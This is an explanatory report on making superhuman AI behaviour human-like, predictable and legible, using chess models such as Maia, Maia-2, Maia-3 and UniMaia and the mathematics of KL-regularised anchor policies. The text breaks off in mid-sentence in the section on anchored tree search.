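# Making superhuman AI act in ways people can recognise and predict

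## What it means for a capable system to act in human-legible ways

The best chess engines, programs that choose chess moves, have been stronger than any human player since about 2005. Club players use them to check their games and pick up ideas. A player tries an engine's recommended move in the next game and a few turns later has a lost position, because the move was good only together with later moves that the player could not find. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an everyday experience and notes that professional commentators call actions that only a computer would take "engine moves". The general problem, which machine learning shares with robotics, is how to make a system that is better than people at a task act in ways that they can recognise, anticipate and build on.

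An extreme case is an ending that could have arisen in the ninth game of the 2010 world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, reports that White can force checkmate in 99 moves and that the only winning first move is king from f2 to g2. The move gives no check and does not advance the pawn that White needs to promote, and the post's two writers admit that neither understands it. A player who copies it still has 98 moves to find. Even the strongest players cannot follow such endings. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov burst out laughing at the task of telling which of two positions, twelve moves apart in a winning line, came first. ChessBase still recommends practising against the databases that hold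 these endings, because human opponents do not understand them either and even a little skill helps a lot. So an action that nobody can explain may have some use as teaching material, though the player has to work to learn from it.

In a game, someone who misreads a system's moves loses a point. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, expect people to stay involved in many other tasks after machines surpass them, because the transition takes a long time, regulations require human oversight of important decisions, or people simply enjoy the activity. A supervisor in such a task has to judge an action before seeing its results. Someone who works alongside the system may have to take over halfway, as a driver does when an automated car hands back control. A learner gains little from actions that make sense only for a much stronger player.

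### Four properties

The words for what is missing here overlap, and authors use them inconsistently. Four properties need separate names.

Behaviour is *human-like* when it resembles what people do in the same situation. The comparison has to be made case by case because, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out, a person and a program can be right about equally often and still make very different decisions. A chess program that wins as many games as a club player may therefore play nothing like one. The choice of people to compare against also matters, since beginners and masters choose different moves.

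Behaviour is *predictable* when an observer who knows the goal can anticipate it, and *legible* when an observer can infer the goal from it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, built a formal account of robot motion on this difference. In their example, a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one nearby. Anyone who knows the target would expect a straight path, but for much of the way that path could lead to either object, so an observer who does not know the target cannot yet identify it. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the red object, the target is clear almost at once. That path is more legible but less predictable. They also give the example of a diary, in which the owner's friends would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised by the more legible script the owner uses for other readers.

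In chess, everyone knows that the program is trying to win, so a move can only be legible by revealing a plan, such as an attack on the king. Game records do not include the players' plans, so predictability is much easier to study from them than legibility.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) divides predictability further. It calls a plan "explicable" if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, and "predictable" only if the observer can single out its remaining steps. On a grid with several equally short routes to a target, each route is explicable, but the observer can't tell in advance which one the agent will take. An odd first step can leave only one way to continue, which makes the remaining steps predictable but the plan as a whole inexplicable. The rest of this report uses "predictable" in its broader sense, for behaviour that an informed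 observer can anticipate.

The fourth property is *skill-compatibility*, which an action has when a weaker partner can take over after it and still do well. Hamade and colleagues, who introduced the term for chess, ask whether the partner can follow up on the move effectively. The partner doesn't have to be able to explain the move because, they reason, a good chess move may have no short explanation, as its merit can lie in a vast tree of variations.

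Human-like play does not guarantee skill-compatibility, since a system that copies a weak player also leaves its partner in a weak player's positions. Hamade and colleagues tested this in a form of team chess where a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays. When the strong partner was a Maia model, a program that imitates human players, the team scored only 7.5 per cent against a team whose strong partner was a superhuman engine. The weak partners were also Maia models, so the result concerns simulated people.

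### How far a stronger system can be predictable

A system's superior strength limits how predictable it can be. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly could play at least as well by making those moves. A system that plays better than its observers must therefore surprise them some of the time. Deep Blue's programmers could still reasonably expect it to steer the game towards a win.

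The entry adds a thought experiment in which an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second player picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations of both players on each turn, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably means that the observer overlooked something, while one from the random player is probably just a bad move. The argument fails in very simple games, where people already know the best play, and it rules out only exact prediction in advance. Legibility and skill-compatibility require only that a person can follow a move after it is played, which may still be possible.

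For a supervisor, knowing where a system will fail can matter more than knowing what it will do next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imagined self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One system's performance can be predicted from the bends in the road alone, and another's from the fog alone, so a passenger can decide when to stay at home. Two others show no simple pattern, which makes the same average much less useful. The paper favours predicting how well a system will perform over predicting its every step, partly because people often want a system to produce what they could not have produced themselves. That reason is fair where people want something new, but such predictions are less helpful to a human partner who has to take the wheel mid-journey and needs to make sense of the action the system has just taken.

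### The technical vocabulary

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board, and a policy might give 60 per cent to one legal move, 30 per cent to another and divide the remaining 10 per cent among the others. Both people and programs have policies in this sense, so one can compare them.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy on records of what people did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the model assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a recorded situation, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. The usual test in chess is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the human player made. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents one of the Maia models, calls it the standard measure for human emulation.

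*Self-play* uses no human examples. The program starts with random moves, plays against copies of itself, and learns from the results which positions tend to win and which moves lead to them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go this way. Leela, its open-source counterpart, can go from random moves to superhuman play in twelve million games, according to McIlroy-Young and colleagues. The procedure does not favour moves that a person would recognise.

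*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program follows one line of play, preferring moves that its policy rates as likely and that have turned out well in earlier lines. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the chance of winning from there and uses that estimate to update its rating of every move that led there. After repeating this hundreds or thousands of times, it typically plays the move it has explored most. Much of an engine's strength comes from search, but so does much of the difficulty in following its play, because the reason for a move may lie many turns ahead.

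An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, computed from results. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw worth half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Ratings are only meaningful within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1500 rating can mean different strengths on different chess sites.

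*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a system's policy π and a human policy τ in a given situation, the formula is

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose that a position offers two moves, and that people play A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A system that plays each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2), which is −0.235 + 0.458, or about 0.22. If the system plays B 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 1.15, and if it plays exactly as people do, the figure is zero. The order of the two policies matters: with the roles reversed, the first comparison gives 0.19. A system that sometimes plays a move to which the human policy gives no probability at all has an infinite divergence, so a penalty based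 on this measure falls hardest on moves that people never make.

These measures of likeness can disagree. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) imitated 16 historical world champions. They found that Monte Carlo tree search made the models less accurate at matching the champions' moves but brought them closer to the champions' styles, as judged by their own measure, which uses a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Anyone claiming that one system is more human-like than another therefore needs to say which measure they used.

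Last, a *reward function* defines a system's goal in numbers. The rules of chess provide one, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

### Games as a model system

Biologists study fruit flies because flies are convenient and some of what they learn carries over to other animals. McIlroy-Young and colleagues wanted a similar model for studying the gap between human and machine decisions, and set three requirements for it. AI must already be superhuman at the task, since otherwise it would be too weak to match the best people. There must be detailed records of many human decisions, including the context and the action chosen. The people must also span a wide range of skill, so that researchers can check how closely AI matches humans at every level.

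Chess meets all three. Engines had surpassed the best human players by 2005. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, and the sites store each position, the move and the time the player took over it. On Lichess, a free site that publishes its games, players range from complete beginners to Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time of the study. The mean rating there was 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000. A strong engine can also estimate how much each move lowers the player's chance of winning, so researchers can measure how good a move is separately from how human it is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues counted a loss of 10 percentage points or more as a blunder.

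The record still has gaps. Most of these games are fast, often with three to ten minutes per player. The study left out the fastest formats and any move made with under 30 seconds left, because players in such a hurry care more about the clock than the position. "Human play" in this literature mostly means quick online play. The files also don't record players' reasons, so two players who make the same move for opposite reasons look identical.

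Chess players agree on what counts as a win, but general-purpose AI, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes, has no specification to check the system against and no single task on which to maximise performance. The possible actions in chess are also fixed. The network behind the first Maia models chooses from 4,672 move codes (8 × 8 × 73), most of them illegal in any given position, while an assistant that writes text or runs software has no such list. A chess move also has no consequences outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Chess can therefore test whether a method makes strong actions easier to follow, but it is little help in testing whether a system has the right aims, because the rules already set the goal.

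### Five answers and what divides them

Researchers have proposed five answers to the problem. The first and most direct is to copy people, mistakes included, by training a policy on their recorded decisions. The second is a compromise that lets the system pursue the goal but penalises it for departing from an *anchor policy*, which imitates people. The departure is usually measured by KL divergence. The third is to have the system choose actions that help a weaker partner, who has to interpret them or continue from them. The fourth is to let the system surpass people without any such constraint and then study what it has found, so that people adapt to the machine. The fifth treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want and tries to infer from it a reward function for the system to pursue. The disagreement between these positions is about three questions: whether a system that copies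 what people do also takes on what they value, whether people play and work better with human-like systems than with merely strong ones, and whether findings from games hold elsewhere.

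## Copy people: predicting the move a person would make

Copying people is attractive because anyone can check, decision by decision, how well it has worked. Researchers can summarise the results as a single percentage, called move-matching accuracy, and break it down by player rating, position difficulty or move quality.

A program that resembles people move by move would also be useful. A 1300-rated player who practises against a program that makes the mistakes typical of that rating will learn to exploit them in real opponents. A coach who knows what players rated 200 points above a pupil would do can recommend a move that is better than the pupil's own and still within reach. And a program that predicts where people go wrong can warn them in time. For each of these uses, the user must be able to set the program to a particular level. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore tried to predict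 the move that a person of a given skill will play, rather than find the best move, as chess programs usually do.

### Weakened engines

Chess sites had offered weak computer opponents for years, mostly by limiting how many turns ahead the engine could search, and Lichess had eight such levels. If an engine that wins and loses about as often as a 1300-rated player also plays like one, there might be no need to build anything new. Chess players doubted that it does, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues knew of no measurements, so they made some.

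They built nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set held 10,000 games between players in the same band. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, leaving roughly 500,000 positions per set. They then ran Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, at 15 search depths.

Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves. At every search depth it matched the moves of 1900-rated players most often, so weakening it did not turn it into a model of weak players. At depth 15 it matched the moves of 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players. One of the strongest versions was the best at predicting 1100-rated players, even though it plays far better than they do.

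Another way to get a weaker program is to stop Leela's self-play training early. Commentators had also described AlphaZero's style as more human than that of older engines. The strongest of the eight Leela versions tested matched up to 46 per cent of moves, but each version's match rate barely changed with the players' rating. One version matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

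A person and an engine can have the same rating and still choose different moves, because a rating only reflects results. Suppose each finds the best move in eight positions out of ten. If they go wrong in different positions, they play the same move in only six. Their mistakes do tend to differ. An engine with a short search rarely overlooks anything within its limit but takes little account of what lies beyond it. A person may leave a piece where the opponent can capture it at once, yet follow a sound plan that pays off 20 moves later. Stockfish is much stronger at depth 15 than at depth 11, but the two versions matched people's moves almost equally often. The strength gained from deeper search evidently has little to do with how people improve.

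### Maia

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on human games, one for each of the same nine bands. They used a small version of Leela's design and trained each network on 12 million Lichess games in which both players belonged to its band. They reserved games from December 2019 for testing. The nine models run from Maia 1100 to Maia 1900.

Training is behavioural cloning. For each position, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the move the person made. A probability of 20 per cent gives a penalty of 1.61, and 50 per cent gives 0.69. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. A second output estimates who will win.

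Maia predicts the move it gives the highest probability. It does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse.

The original paper states that Maia received the previous 12 half-moves, six by each player, as well as the current position, and that these moves added about 3 percentage points to its accuracy. Later papers disagree about whether Maia received this history, but the original is the best authority. *Chessformer* lists Maia among the models without history, whereas *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier models as taking six positions.

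The table lists some of the programs, with the rating band where each was most accurate and its accuracy in that band. All of them used the same test sets.

| Program | Best-matched human band | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, middling version | 1400 | 40.2% |
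| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every Maia model predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela across the range from 1100 to 1900. Even the worst pairing, Maia 1900 predicting 1100-rated players, reached 46 per cent, as high as Leela's best result. Each Maia model is most accurate for players rated close to the band on which it trained, usually slightly above it, and its accuracy falls steadily for players rated higher or lower. A user can therefore choose a level and get the decisions typical of it, which neither way of weakening an engine had achieved.

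The Maia models still play more alike than you would expect from their labels. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, and neighbouring models in the comparison agree in nearly 80 per cent. Much of what Maia learned is common to club players, and a smaller part distinguishes weaker players from stronger ones.

### Predicting blunders

A program can warn a player by predicting that their next move is likely to be bad, even if it can't predict the move itself. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to do this on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would have been right half the time. The network was right in 67.7 per cent of cases when it received only the board position, and in 71.7 per cent when it also received the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation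 of the position. A simpler statistical method was right in 56.4 and 63.0 per cent of cases respectively.

The researchers also tried using the move-prediction models to spot blunders, but the specialised network was far better at this than they were. Imitating players and warning them about blunders are therefore partly separate tasks, even though both use the same records.

The equal split in the test makes the network look more useful than it would be during a game. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder and the network is right 71.7 per cent of the time on both blunders and sound moves. In 100 moves, it would flag about seven of the ten blunders, but also about 25 of the 90 sound moves, so fewer than one warning in four would be justified. A coach could set a stricter threshold to reduce false warnings, but the network would then miss more blunders.

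Predictions about groups were more accurate. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who reached them had blundered, and it was right 76.9 per cent of the time. A single player's blunder may be due to chance, but a blunder that many players make depends more on the position. A coach could use such predictions to choose exercises, although positions that recur this often come almost entirely from the beginning and end of games.

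### One model for every rating

Nine separately trained networks are awkward to use for coaching because their predictions may not fit together. They may predict that players at one level find the right move, players at the next level make a terrible mistake, and players one level higher are fine again. People improve more steadily than that, and a pupil who wants to know how players at the next level play needs consistent predictions.

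Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, Maia-2. It divides players into 11 rating bands and learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each band. The player's and the opponent's embeddings both influence which features of the position count most towards the prediction. The original Maia ignored the opponent's level. The researchers wanted Maia-2 to cover games between players of different levels too, but these are rare, so they gave them extra weight in training. They also removed the game history from the input so that Maia-2 works on puzzles and other positions without a preceding game.

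One test of consistency counts the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rises at every step up the rating scale. In a random sample, this held for 1 per cent of positions with the original Maia models and 27 per cent with Maia-2. In nearly three-quarters of positions, then, Maia-2 still sometimes predicts that a higher-rated player is less likely to find the correct move.

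The gain in accuracy was smaller. On its own test set of medium-length games, Maia-2 averaged 53.25 per cent accuracy across three groups of players, against 51.39 per cent for the best single Maia model. In practice, though, people would choose a Maia model to suit the player. With the most suitable of the three tested Maia models for each group, the average rises to 52.4 per cent and Maia-2's lead falls to less than one percentage point.

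Maia-2 improved more clearly on *perplexity*, lowering it from 4.67 to 4.07. Perplexity takes account of all the probabilities a model assigns, not just its top choice. It is e raised to the power of the average penalty used in training. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely moves.

### Individual players

Two players rated 1500 are in the same rating band but may differ in how readily they attack, and a personal coach should be able to tell them apart. Researchers had already adjusted Maia to individuals by continuing its training on one person's games, but this helped only when there were about 5,000 games per person. Playing that many would take around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have done it.

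Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to about 20 with a model called Maia4All. They first chose players with long records from every rating band to serve as prototypes. They replaced the embedding shared by each band with a personal one for each prototype, then trained the network further to respond to these finer differences. For a new player, a second network compares the player's moves with those of the prototypes and blends the embeddings of the most similar ones into a starting point. Training on the new player's own games then adjusts only this embedding.

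With 20 games, Maia4All predicted the moves of players new to the model with 53.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.5 per cent for Maia-2. Without the prototypes, accuracy with the same 20 games was only 51.9 per cent. With 500 games, Maia4All reached 53.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the first 20.

A gain of 1.8 percentage points is small, about 14 more correct predictions in 800 moves. But the matching network identified the right player from 1,100 prototypes 89 per cent of the time, using only 800 positions. A player's small preferences seldom decide a single move, but they add up over hundreds of moves and can identify the player. The network had trained on these players, so the identification result shows less about new players than the accuracy figures do.

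### Maia-3

Maia-3, the latest model in the series, uses the Chessformer architecture. Chessformer is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer divides its input into units and calculates how much each unit should influence every other. Chessformer's units are the 64 squares of the board, whereas Maia-2 used the same mechanism on abstract features of the position.

The distance between two words in a sentence is a reasonable guide to how closely they are connected, but distance on a chessboard depends on the piece. A rook on c1 may reach the far end of its file in one move but needs two to reach a diagonally adjacent square. Chessformer therefore uses a summary of the whole position to compute how much each square should influence every other. In one example in *Chessformer*, this calculation highlights the squares a rook's move away from c1, while the ordinary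 transformer mechanism highlights the important pieces. Together, they highlight a pinned black knight on c5. In small versions of the model, this technique raised accuracy from about 54.7 to 55.4 per cent.

Maia-3 also drops the rating bands. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them in proportion. For a rating k, the formula is

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

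The embedding for a 1500-rated player is a mixture of 70 per cent the weak embedding and 30 per cent the strong one. The model takes one mixture for the player and another for the opponent. CSSLab's public release, *Maia-3*, lets users set the two ratings separately.

The largest version has 79 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It matched the human move in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0 per cent and the original Maia 51.6 per cent. The previous best was 55.9 per cent, by Allie, a model with 355 million parameters that also used search.

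*Chessformer* tested two ways to predict players' moves more accurately. Giving a small version of the model the last seven positions as well as the current one raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, mostly on weaker players. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Making the network larger helped mostly with strong players. The paper's explanation is that weaker players are simple to model but inconsistent, so the best remaining clues concern the particular person, and earlier moves supply some of them. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a larger network helps.

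The same architecture also made the Leela engine stronger. The researchers trained a new network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. They then ran matches of 2,000 games at three time limits against a Leela with an older network of about the same size. The new version gained 105 to 112 Elo points, equivalent to an expected score of about 0.65. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three online computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

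*Chessformer* concludes from this that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. This is true of the architecture, since the same way of representing a chessboard serves both purposes. But the human model and the engine are separate networks, and each learned the moves in its own training data. These results do not make the stronger engine's moves any easier for a person to follow.

### Clocks and written instructions

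None of the Maia models accounts for the time a player has left, although people play differently when they are short of it. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) adds the clock and the last 20 moves to a model with 15.3 million parameters. It compares three versions on the same 1.1 million positions from medium-length games. With the board and the ratings alone, the model matched 47.6 per cent of moves. Adding the move history raised this to 52.9 per cent, and adding the clock as well raised it to 55.2 per cent. Both additions helped in all 11 rating bands.

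The clock result is plausible and new to this line of models, but the gain from history looks too large. In the first five moves of a game, history and clock together raised accuracy by 12.6 points, from 39.5 to 52.1 per cent. At that stage the board shows nearly everything that has happened except the order of the moves. A gain that large suggests that the version without history made poor use of the board position, which would exaggerate the value of the additions. *Otter* also claims to surpass Maia-2, but this is untested because it takes Maia-2's figure from the earlier paper instead of running that model on its own test positions.

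*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets a user ask for a certain opening or playing strength in ordinary words instead of entering a number. It keeps a strong Leela network fixed and adds a text encoder, which turns the written description into adjustments to the network's move probabilities. Training on human games shaped these adjustments. When the prompt described the opening so far, UniMaia matched 70.9 per cent of the moves in a test of opening play, against 50.3 per cent for the Leela network alone. Some of that gain must come from the training on human games, since the original Maia, which takes no prompts, scored 55.8 per cent.

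A written prompt controls the model's play less precisely than a rating setting does. The model card for *UniMaia* suggests the prompt "A cautious club player is playing White", but warns that similar phrasings can produce different moves and that the model may not follow the prompt. The training prompts came from templates filled with ratings, titles, time controls and openings, none of which records whether a player was cautious. At very low ratings, which were missing from the training data, the model drifts back towards stronger play, probably because the underlying Leela network still influences its moves.

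These papers use test sets with different time controls, rating mixes and rules about which moves to leave out, so their headline percentages can't be combined into a single ranking. The table shows three cases in which researchers compared a newer model with both Maia and Maia-2 on the same positions. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test positions | Maia | Maia-2 | Newer model |
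|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games by players new to Maia4All | 51.3% | 51.5% | Maia4All, 20 games each: 53.2% |
| Fast games, the set used for Maia-3 | 51.6% | 52.0% | Maia-3: 57.1% |
| Sample of the original Maia test positions | 50.7% | 52.5% | UniMaia: 56.7% |

### The ceiling on accuracy

A score of 57 per cent is better than it sounds, because the maximum is below 100 per cent. Suppose that 100 players of the same rating reach the same position, and that 60 play move A and 40 play move B. A predictor that receives only the position and the rating must give the same answer all 100 times, so it can be right at most 60 times, by naming A. Over a whole test set, the maximum score is the average share of players who choose the most popular move.

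More information can raise the ceiling on accuracy. If the 40 who chose B were mostly short of time, a model given the clock can distinguish many of them from the others. If the choice depends on personal taste, a model of individual players can do the same. But Tang and colleagues point out that the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position, and no record of past games removes that variation.

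Nobody knows exactly how high the ceiling on accuracy is. Researchers could measure it directly only if many people faced the same position, and positions from the middle of a game hardly ever recur. *Chessformer* suggests that accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent for low and intermediate players, and that most of the room for improvement lies with strong players. If so, a model that predicts 50 per cent of weak players' moves could be much closer to its ceiling than one that predicts 60 per cent of masters' moves.

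The 60–40 example also shows a deeper weakness. For that position, the next table compares a model that gives the true human proportions with one that is overconfident and one that allows for no variation. *Expected accuracy*, which Siu and Istead report alongside the usual measure, is the average probability that a model gave to the move the person played.

| Probability given to A and B | Top-choice accuracy | Expected accuracy | Perplexity |
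|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 52% | 1.96 |
| 90% and 10% | 60% | 58% | 2.68 |
| 100% and 0% | 60% | 60% | infinite |

Top-choice accuracy gives all three models the same score. Expected accuracy ranks the least human model first, because it rewards putting more weight on the popular move. Only perplexity, where lower is better, ranks the model with the true proportions first. Sogliuzzo and colleagues similarly object to move accuracy because it uses a single answer per position and so misses the natural variability of human decisions.

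The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Siu and Istead also trained a version of UniMaia with extra information about time and about how games end. On the sample of the original Maia positions, the extra training lowered top-choice accuracy from 56.7 to 56.2 per cent but raised expected accuracy from 43.2 to 44.9 per cent. Neither figure measures whether a person would find the program more human to play against, and Siu and Istead ran no tests with people.

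### Why the most common move is not a typical player

Maia always plays the move it predicts people are most likely to make, which works like a vote among the players it learned from. Suppose that in each of ten positions, 70 per cent of those players find the good move and the rest make various mistakes. The average player then makes three mistakes in ten moves. A program that always plays the most common move makes none, because the most common move is always the good one, so it can play better than nearly all the people it copies.

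The program reproduces only the mistakes that most players make. If 60 per cent of players fall into a certain trap, the program falls into it every time. It doesn't reproduce individual lapses, such as leaving a piece unprotected while looking at the other side of the board. This makes it a worse sparring partner, because learning to notice such lapses is a large part of what a club player needs. The absence of these lapses may also explain why most of the Maia models in the first table match players slightly above their own band, although McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not test that explanation.

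The accuracy figures fit this account. All the Maia models predicted bad human moves less accurately than good ones, though they still beat Leela on both. *Otter* has the same weakness, which Tarun Kumar S attributes to its training. Blunders are rare, so a model that favours the usual move at each level will underpredict them.

The remedy is to draw moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. CSSLab's release has a "temperature" setting for this. At 0 the program always plays its top choice, and at higher values it plays less likely moves more often. If the probabilities are right, drawing from them makes the program err as often as people do. In the 60–40 position, it plays B four times in ten, as people do. It then matches a given person's move only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 per cent for a program that always plays the top choice, even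 though it imitates people more faithfully.

A real player who starts an attack usually continues it. A program that draws each move separately from the habits of a whole rating band may start a game like one person and continue it like another, even if each move is plausible for somebody. Models that use history or a personal embedding should have less of this problem, but accuracy on single positions doesn't measure consistency across moves.

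*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whole games instead. It modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, on a network with Maia-3's architecture, using only their games against opponents outside the group. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games, and the results were compared with 1,609 real games between the same players that had been kept out of the training. One way of personalising the network mainly brought the balance of wins, draws and losses closer to the real record, while another mainly made the choice of openings more accurate. With the second method, of all 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight names, the correct one gave the best match to the real openings.

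To get elite-level games, however, Hanna combined imitation with a chess engine. The network had first trained on players of all strengths, so he limited each choice to the five most likely moves and used Stockfish to lower the probability of those that worsened the player's position.

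## Pursue the goal while staying close to human behaviour

Hanna's need for Stockfish fits a wider pattern in which networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. Always playing the most common move helps the weakest Maia models, but Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that this advantage disappears for models trained on stronger players. As the players get stronger, the models trained on their games improve by much less than the players do, and Maia 1900 falls hundreds of Elo points short of people rated 1900 to 1999 in all but the fastest games. In Go, programs that imitated masters' games reached only a middling expert level on online servers. A likely reason is that strong players calculate, while a network that picks a move without looking ahead can copy only the results of that calculation,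 and only in positions similar to those it was trained on.

Pure optimisation fails in a different way, by producing odd play that hurts a program when it needs other players' cooperation. Odd play does no harm in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because self-play converges on a strategy that doesn't lose on average from a balanced start, whatever the opponent does. But a complex game may allow any number of conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. For example, they say, programs that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. An earlier self-play program called DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, but in the full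 seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

Charging the system for every departure from an anchor policy is meant to avoid both failures.

### The objective and its solution

Write τ(a) for the probability that the anchor policy gives to action a, and Q(a) for the action's value, such as the expected score after playing it. The system chooses the policy π that maximises

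Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the expected value. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty for departing from human behaviour. At λ = 0 the system takes the action with the highest expected value, and as λ grows its policy approaches the human one. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty in training.

The best policy has a simple form:

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

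where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best, rearrange the formula to give Q(a) = λ · ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · ln Z, and put that in place of Q(a) in the objective. The objective becomes

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The system cannot change the first part. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the total is highest when π equals π\*.

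The system starts with the probability that a human would take each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. In a chess position with three reasonable moves, for example, the value of each move could be its expected score.

| Move | Human probability | Value | Policy at λ = 0.5 | Policy at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
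| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

At λ = 0.5, the system behaves much like a person who finds the strong move C twice as often as usual. Its expected score rises only from 0.545 to 0.567, and its divergence from the human policy is just 0.02. At λ = 0.1, it plays C two times in three and its expected score rises to 0.78, but the divergence is 1.41. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the values, so a program that scores games from −1 to 1 needs a λ twice as large as one that scores them from 0 to 1 for the same effect.

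### The limit on novelty

Dividing the formula for one move by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(b)/π\*(a) = τ(b)/τ(a) · exp((Q(b) − Q(a))/λ).

A rare move b therefore overtakes the human favourite a only if

Q(b) − Q(a) > λ · ln(τ(a)/τ(b)).

In the example, people play A 14 times as often as C, and the natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64. C is better by 0.40, so it overtakes A once λ drops below 0.40/2.64, or about 0.15.

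Now suppose that people play the favourite half the time and the rare move once in 10,000 games, which is roughly how often AlphaGo estimated a person would play its move 37 against Lee Sedol. The ratio is 5,000 and its natural logarithm is about 8.5. With λ = 0.1, the rare move must be better by 0.85 on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, so the system would prefer it only if the favourite were worth less than 0.15. With λ = 0.02, the required advantage falls to 0.17, which a very good move might well have.

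Because the required advantage depends on the logarithm of a move's human probability, it grows slowly as the move becomes rarer. If the move were ten times rarer still, the required advantage at λ = 0.02 would rise by only 0.05. But a move with a human probability of exactly zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its value. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so for moves that hardly anyone has played, the threshold depends on the network's probability estimates where it has the least data.

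The penalty depends only on how rarely people play a move, whether they avoid it because it loses, because it is out of fashion, or because nobody has thought of it. The value term should separate the good moves from the bad ones, as long as the values are accurate. But nothing in the objective distinguishes a good move that people would understand at once from an equally rare good move that would baffle them. The anchor makes a system more human-like, and any gain in legibility is a side effect.

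### Anchored tree search

Monte Carlo tree search already contains something close to this objective. At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest total of

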